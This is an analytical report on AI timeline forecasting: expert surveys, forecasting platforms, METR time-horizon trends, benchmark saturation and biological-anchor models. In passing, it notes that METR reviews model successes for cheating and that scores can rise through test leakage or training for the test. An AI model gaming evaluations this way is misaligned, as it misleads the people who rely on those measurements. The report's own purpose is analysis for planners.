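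AI Impacts also cleaned up the data by removing duplicates, survey results entered as one person's prediction, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries that were not about general AI. Its researchers added a few predictions they knew of. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, that left 65 predictions, and the median date was still 2030.

In the cleaned data, the median prediction put AI thirty years ahead, and the six earliest predictions were all shorter than that. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, so the pioneers were probably unusually optimistic. Apart from them, people before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years ahead. People who made public statements tended to give dates about ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys,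 presumably because someone with a surprising forecast has more reason to publish it.

The sample was still unrepresentative after cleaning. Muehlhauser attributed 46 of the 65 predictions to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who commissioned the search had links to those futurists. A search through machine-learning researchers' writing might have found quite different dates.

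Even so, the idea that forecasters place AI a comfortable distance in the future may be partly right. Muehlhauser suggests that people with no idea when a technology will arrive choose something between ten and fifty years. Ten seems like the earliest reasonable answer when there is no clear path to the technology, and more than fifty seems overconfident. From a chart of past forecasts, he judged that the median predicted date had moved about one year later each year.

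If AI progress resembles Yudkowsky's yearly die roll, with the same chance of success each year, even a perfect forecaster's predicted date moves back by a year for every year that AI doesn't arrive. Most of the 95 predictions had not come due when Armstrong and Sotala studied them. A 2011 prediction that AI would arrive within twenty years, for example, can't be proved wrong until 2031. The collection is therefore poor evidence that current forecasts are too early, though it is good evidence that forecasters disagree, since their dates cover about a century and can't all be close to right, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* observes.

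### Short-range forecasts that were too slow

In the first of Grace's surveys, AI researchers estimated when machines would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared those estimates with what happened. The researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as a standard method for sorting a list, in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also estimated that in 2026 AI would give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer, and it did so in 2022.

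The researchers were too optimistic about some other tasks. They expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021 and to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but it had done neither when Asterisk made the comparison. Because some forecasts were too early and others too late, adding or subtracting a fixed number of years would have improved some and made others worse.

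Forecasters without a stake in AI made a larger mistake about mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which skilled forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on several benchmarks by June 2022. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best models solved about 7% of them in 2021. The forecasters expected 12.7% a year later, but the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best model reached 67.5%.

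Forecasters made a similar miss in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems.

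A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters' score on this question is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the specialists' is 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

One bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. This score is more worrying because Steinhardt's results showed that another group of skilled forecasters had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics a year earlier. The two results are not fully independent, because both concern mathematics during the same few years, but they show that a good record on other subjects did not prevent large errors about AI. Underestimating progress was also the more dangerous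 error for a government that relied on superforecasters for a warning, because the event happened when they considered it very unlikely.

### Short-range forecasts that were too fast

In 2021, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described how he expected AI to develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right and lists a few exceptions. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. The praise comes from one of his later co-authors, and readers can disagree about whether a loosely worded story came true. But Kokotajlo was clearly right that AI would improve quickly, at a time when Steinhardt's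 forecasters expected much slower progress in mathematics.

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, published with others in April 2025, contains more numbers and describes AI progress month by month through 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario, compared its first year with events and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. If everything continued at that rate, a development that the scenario put two years after publication would take about three years (2/0.65). The actual delay could be longer or shorter, because the scenario has AI speeding up its own development and the 65% is an average over very different quantities.

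The scenario's figures for company revenues were too low, according to a reply from one of the graders at Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI. One of its worst scores was for how much AI speeds up programmers, and much of that error came from overestimating the benefit in early 2025. The scenario appeared before METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog gives this as the reason for the overestimate. It says that the benefit did grow over the year, but that nobody knows exactly how much, so the low score might be unfair.

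The 65% is less precise than it looks because the forecasters chose what to measure, how to weigh the results and how to handle their own change of mind. They deserve credit for writing a scenario anyone could check and for publishing a grade below 100%. Few people who gave dates for human-level AI in earlier decades did either.

Forecasters as a whole also expected more AI progress in 2025 than occurred, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The author doesn't think forecasters should change their views much as a result. They may have overcorrected after the earlier surprises, but one year is too little to tell.

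A forecast of when AGI will arrive can also look good for a while if the developments leading up to it go roughly as expected. The 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a member of the Effective Altruism Forum graded eight of the series' main predictions. The grader judged three to be on track, four to be undecided or too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade, to be clearly wrong. These grades don't settle whether AGI will arrive by 2027, which is the prediction that matters most to someone preparing for it.

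### From test scores to a date

The founders of AI predicted general intelligence too early. Outside forecasters in 2021 and 2022 predicted too little progress in mathematics, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress across the whole field than occurred in 2025. A planner can't correct for all of these errors by shifting every forecast in one direction. Neither the founders' failures nor the surprise at the Mathematical Olympiad justifies moving a forecast made today by twenty years.

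A planner should not simply adopt the AGI date of whoever best forecast the latest benchmark results. Drawing on research into expertise, Armstrong and Sotala note that experts tend to judge better when a task repeats, when they quickly learn whether they were right and when they can break the problem into parts. Forecasting benchmark scores meets the first two conditions far better than forecasting the arrival of human-level AI does. The spreadsheet mistake does not affect this argument, which is based on the nature of the task rather than on the 95 predictions.

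Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from steady work from progress that needs a new idea. People can estimate fairly well when a large engineering project will finish, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Skill at forecasting next year's scores should help predict when human-level AI will arrive if more computing power and engineering are enough to reach it, but much less if some unknown idea is missing. Forecasters disagree about which is true, and a good short-range record is compatible with both.

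A forecaster who knew exactly how fast AI benchmark scores would rise would still need to know what score counts as human-level AI. If a general index of AI ability rises by ten points a year and human-level AI requires 20 to 200 more points, it is two to twenty years away, and better forecasts of the yearly rise would not narrow that range. Among the forecasters for 2025, those who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But people can agree about the benchmarks and still give very different dates, because some think high scores are weaker evidence of the ability to do real work. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the AI company Mechanize.

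Kokotajlo's own dates have moved much earlier. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* converts into a median of very roughly 2070. In 2021 he wrote his largely accurate account of the years to 2026, and in 2025 he helped write a scenario in which AI overtakes people within about three years. Changing his mind as evidence came in may have been reasonable. But a government that had planned around his 2018 median would have expected half a century to prepare, and by 2025 he would have been warning it about the next few years.

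## What expert surveys and forecasting platforms say

A government that had planned around Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2018 would have had to redo its plans several times. Asking hundreds of people gives a steadier answer than following one person, but different groups give dates more than a decade apart. The wording of the questions explains a good part of the difference.

### How the surveys of AI researchers work

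Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four email surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. For the latest, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in any of six venues in 2023, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. About 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 researchers and published the results in September 2026.

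Nine in ten people did not reply, so the result could be badly off if those who replied think differently about AI from those who did not. Grace and colleagues looked for this problem in the 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but this kind of check cannot show what the people who did not reply think about AI.

Each participant in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gets a random selection of the questions. Some of those asked about high-level machine intelligence name the years by which they think it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others give the probability that it will exist by each of a few fixed dates. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, which gives a probability for every year, and then average all the curves. The published date is the year in which the average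 reaches 50%.

A date calculated by averaging respondents' forecasts can differ a lot from what a typical researcher believes. Suppose six out of ten respondents give a 10% chance of arrival by 2035 and the other four give 80%. The average is 38%, which none of them gave, while the median is 10%.

| When researchers answered | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
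|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and hardly changed in the 2022 survey. It then moved about twelve years earlier in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those last two surveys. New wording can't explain the jump, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to earlier ones. A change in respondents could explain some of it, because 2,778 people took part in 2023, compared with 738 in 2022.

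AI Impacts published the 2042 date 21 months after surveying the respondents. When they answered, they could not have seen any of the models released in 2025 or 2026.

They also probably included too few people from the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey think so because those companies publish less and less in the venues from which the sample was drawn. Including more of their staff would probably have produced an earlier date. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. The earlier date wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. Company staff see unreleased models, but like the AGI researchers in Armstrong's comparison,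 they may have chosen the work because they already expected human-level AI soon.

### What the wording does to the date

In the latest survey, the forecast date for full automation of labour was still 56 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same definition in different ways can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

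People tend to give earlier forecasts when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. For example, a researcher asked when the chance of human-level AI will reach 50% might say 2040, while a colleague with much the same view, asked how likely it is by 2040, might say 30%. Asking for a year implies that the chance will reach 50% at some point, which may nudge people towards a date they can imagine. AI Impacts combines both kinds of answer, so its published date falls between the two.

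An error of ten to fifteen years is two or three times the change between the last two surveys. But AI Impacts has kept its questions almost the same, so any bias in them should be similar each time. A planner can therefore be fairly confident that researchers now expect human-level AI much sooner than they used to, given the move from 2061 to 2042, but much less confident about the 2042 date itself.

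Forecasts can change greatly with the question asked, as a poll by the news site Cybernews shows. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, it asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such AI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. These groups make up 66% of the sample, and the median answer falls around 2029 to 2031.

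That is more than ten years earlier than AI Impacts' date, but Cybernews asked nearly two years later and set a lower bar, since its definition doesn't require AI to do every task or to cost less than human workers. Its sample of 103 was also small. Of those respondents, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have said both. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between steady engineering and new ideas suggests that those respondents' dates are the least trustworthy.

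### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and also surveys superforecasters. In April and May 2026, it asked about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

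The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% some years later, when the forecast that assumes arrival before 2100 reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same people.

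The superforecasters gave the earlier date, even though superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. But they don't expect faster progress on every question. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that AI would advance as far in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024, while superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% in scenarios where AI did better than human researchers on month-long research projects.

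LEAP's questions are also unusual because some of them ask what the panel itself will conclude. In one, experts estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress matched events best. The institute originally reported the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but corrected this after a critic who writes as titotal pointed out the mistake, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but that would be a forecast of how the panel will split, not the probability of rapid progress.

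The AGI question asks for the probability that most panellists will agree that AGI exists. Yudkowsky expects people to keep arguing about the signs of AGI until the end. If he is right, AGI could exist for some time before most panellists agreed that it did.

### Dates that move later while AI improves

Metaculus is a website where anyone can publish a forecast, which the site scores once the answer is known. On 26 July 2026, its median forecast was 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Each question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a version of the Turing test.

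Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts on such questions falling from fifty years away to five, even for questions that include a robotics task. But the forecast date for weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, a period of fast progress.

A forecast's median date can move later without any bad news about AI. The hypothetical forecaster from earlier gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within ten. If two years pass without it, the new median splits the remaining 90% in half. It falls where the original forecast reached 55%, which is after the original ten-year mark, even though the forecaster has learned only that AI didn't arrive early. Lead time has grown only if the median has moved later by more than the time that has passed.

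The question's conditions may also have made the forecast date later. AI can get much better at programming and mathematics without anyone running the specific tests that Metaculus requires, and laboratories have little to gain from running them. Forecasters may therefore be predicting when someone will run the tests, rather than when AI could pass them.

In January 2026, Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had moved their dates later over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. He added that real-world inertia would delay wider social change, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027* and that his own date had moved later, to around 2030, as quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could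 be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

Nobody knows how much each of these contributed. A planner who read the later date as a sign that AI had slowed down could easily be wrong.

### The change of mind in November 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They cited new results on the length of tasks AI can complete, and faster progress in coding than they had expected.

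On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median forecast for such an AI moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. The group put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

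Other experts were just as alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Paul Christiano saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. In 2018 he had put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported to defence readers in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

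These forecasts are closer to one warning than to several independent ones. Lifland and his co-authors call the METR report their biggest single source. Cotra works for METR and is married to Christiano. Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the report, saying it could help competitors. If METR's estimate is wrong, most of these forecasters will be wrong too.

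They also have interests in the matter. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. METR takes no money from AI laboratories but depends on them for access, and one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want companies to pause or slow frontier AI development, and an early date helps their case and makes the title of their best-known scenario look more accurate. But in the winter Kokotajlo had switched to a later date, which did neither, so it is hard to believe that he simply picks the date that suits him.

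Leaders of AI laboratories have their own reasons to talk about speed. On the personal blog *2027*, therandomarchivist quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of models and that he expected more of this over the next twelve months. Neither gave a date for human-level AI. OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, but companies set targets partly to attract investors and staff, and missing one has few consequences.

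Several people who take fast progress seriously thought that others had overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He complained that many people were only now reacting to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings but had become less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. He points out that METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, so people who think a lack of data will hold AI back in other fields have learned nothing new about that.

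Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than the influential forecasts imply.

### What a planner can take from the spread

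Differing definitions explain only part of this wide disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Surveying more of them would make the average more stable but not more accurate, because their shared errors don't cancel out.

The incentives for accuracy are weak too. Anonymous survey respondents face no penalty for a wrong date. Metaculus forecasters lose points for one, but someone who predicts 2050 loses them only when human-level AI arrives, and by then the points may not matter to them. People with a public reputation have more to lose from a bad forecast, but they are also the ones with causes and companies to promote.

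For a measure that will be ready at the end of 2027, the probability that AI arrives first is more useful to a planner than the median arrival date. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Lifland and his co-authors gave AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, with a midpoint of 50%. The definitions differ, but both are demanding. The planner's estimate will depend on how much they trust each group.

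| Weight on the survey | Weight on Lifland and his co-authors | Chance that AI arrives before the measure is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

Even a planner who trusts the survey four times as much ends up with a risk nearly twice as high as the survey's. Most of the early risk comes from the minority who expect AI soon, and a group median does not show their views. To get back down to 10%, the planner would have to be sure that this minority is wrong, and nothing in the record of AI forecasting justifies that certainty.

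These forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Grace and her co-authors asked respondents to suppose that science continues undisrupted, and Lifland and his co-authors assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A government that can slow development can't treat either date as fixed, since its own decisions may change it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to say how their dates would change under different policies. For example, a panel could answer the same question twice, once as usual and once supposing that the leading companies pause for a year. A government could use the difference to estimate how much lead time a pause might add.

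## Measured trends and the models built on them

How much we can trust the forecasts by Lifland and his co-authors depends on the figures they extrapolate. Most of these figures measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, how well models do on tests, or how much AI already speeds up work at the companies that build it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what test scores meant in practice.

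METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task, asking them to finish as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, since √(1 × 4) = 2.

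METR runs each model six times on every task and reviews suspicious successes for cheating. It then fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls from near 100% on short tasks towards 0% on long ones. If *t* is the length of a task and *H* is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*), where *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

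If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours, those two points make *k* equal to 1 and determine the rest of the curve. METR's chart shows similar horizons for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 25% |

On this curve, someone who can accept only one failure in a hundred could give the model tasks of about ten minutes. The curve may be wrong at a 99% success rate. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

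The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

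### Three answers about the speed of growth

The first five figures below come from the revised estimates that METR (2026) released in January, and the ranges are its 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release or test date | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
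| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering recent models' values by up to 20%, so the January figures are not perfectly comparable with later ones. Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, was still the newest model on METR's chart in August.

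The time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The estimate since 2024 reflects current conditions more closely, but it is based on few models and depends on which tasks METR uses. On the old set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR then enlarged the set to 228 and repaired or removed flawed tasks, which lowered its time horizon estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. The revised set has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

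Many forecasters estimate a doubling time of about four months. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had revised his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had revised his to 4.5. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* expects the faster growth to end in 2026 or 2027. It links this growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A company can increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small part of the computing budget, but once it is a large part, that spending can grow little faster than the budget.

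### From twelve hours to a working year

If a model had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and that horizon doubles every *T* days, the horizon reaches *H* hours after *T* × log₂(*H*/12) days. A work-month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
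| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

A public measure that takes two years to prepare, with work starting in November 2026, would be ready in November 2028. In two of the three rows, AI would by then complete half of the year-long tasks of the kind METR uses. In the slowest row, it would reach that point little more than a year later.

Forecasts also depend on the starting value. METR's time-horizon range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.8 to 12.2 hours, about two doublings. With a doubling time of four months, that uncertainty alone spreads the forecast date over roughly eight months.

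### What the extrapolation leaves out

A 50% success rate is too low for most work that nobody will check. If the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in the example above, it reaches any given length two doublings later. At four months per doubling, AI would complete half of month-long tasks in May 2027 and 80% of them in about January 2028.

METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including driving and operating a computer. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed in length, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A field where AI's horizon is a hundred times shorter than on the original tasks is 6.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every four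 months, that is a lag of a little over two years.

Even within software, the tests are tidier than ordinary work, because each one contains everything needed to complete it and a program can score the answer. The people METR times are like new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. The models did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests.

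Naam has tried to measure how much this matters. He estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, using the success rates each company has published for AI on its internal tasks. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from general test scores gave horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

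Part of this gap was expected, because an expert on a project may work up to ten times faster than the people in METR's timings. The untidiness of real work could plausibly explain the remaining factor of three or four. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, performance on real work is about five doublings behind performance on the tests, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Together with the higher success rate, this lag would move the middle row's date for a work-month from May 2027 to about September 2029.

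But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months is a short period, and employees may give the models harder jobs as they improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Still, his comparison is a strong reason not to treat the dates in the table as dates for real work.

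Forecasters also have to decide how long a time horizon the development they are predicting would require. In April, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for full automation of coding from three years to one. That change alone brings his forecast date forward by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his doubling time. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does.

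### How quickly tests wear out

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond them and depends on a few failures and an assumption about the shape of the curve relating success to task length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the test could barely separate the best models. Since May, METR's chart has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

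This makes the extrapolation hard to check when checking would be most useful. At the fastest rate, an AI model would first reach a one-work-month horizon in January 2027, but with its current tests METR could not distinguish that from a horizon of two or three days.

AI models have saturated other tests as quickly. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected 43-problem version in September 2026, then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after launching it.

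ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than half as long. It consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% for Astra on 3 September with the foundation's standard software. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

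Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. A test gives little warning while every model scores near zero, and none once every model scores near the maximum. On ARC-AGI-3, the period between those two stages lasted under six months, which is less time than most legislation takes. Scores can also rise because the questions have leaked into the training data, or because companies train for the test. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend tests with new questions every month and some questions that only a small group ever sees.

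### A steadier index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to track AI progress for longer than any single benchmark can. Epoch AI uses the results of many models on many benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. As old benchmarks saturate, it can add harder ones and place them on the same scale using models that were tested on both.

On this index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 16 points in the first 21 months and about 25 in the next 21. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to around April 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. The sudden rise on ARC-AGI-3 happened during this steady growth, so it is poor evidence that AI progress as a whole suddenly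 accelerated.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This supports the middle row of the extrapolation, but it isn't independent evidence, because the rule comes from METR's own results. The rule also may not hold for models beyond the range METR can measure.

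The index is also limited as a warning because outsiders can test only the models they can use. Anthropic keeps a similar index that includes unreleased models. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in speed, could explain the scores of the released models alone. The scores of the unreleased models rule out that explanation, and only people with access to those models could have noticed the acceleration in time.

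### Anchoring the date to the brain

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It then estimates when somebody could afford that much computation.

She based her estimates of the amount of computation on biology. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. That is a low estimate, since a machine might learn less efficiently than a child. Her highest estimate, about 10⁴¹, was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. She placed several estimates between these, based on how much training a neural network the size of a brain might need, and gave each a probability.

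In her model, three trends make the required computation affordable. She assumed that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years and that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a limit set by the size of the economy.

Without the limits, the two halvings, each taking two and a half years, and the doubling every two years add up to 1.3 doublings a year, so affordable training grows tenfold about every two and a half years. If Cotra's estimate of the brain's computing power were a thousand times too low, the forecast date would be nearly eight years too early. The 17 orders of magnitude between her lowest and highest anchors correspond to about 43 years.

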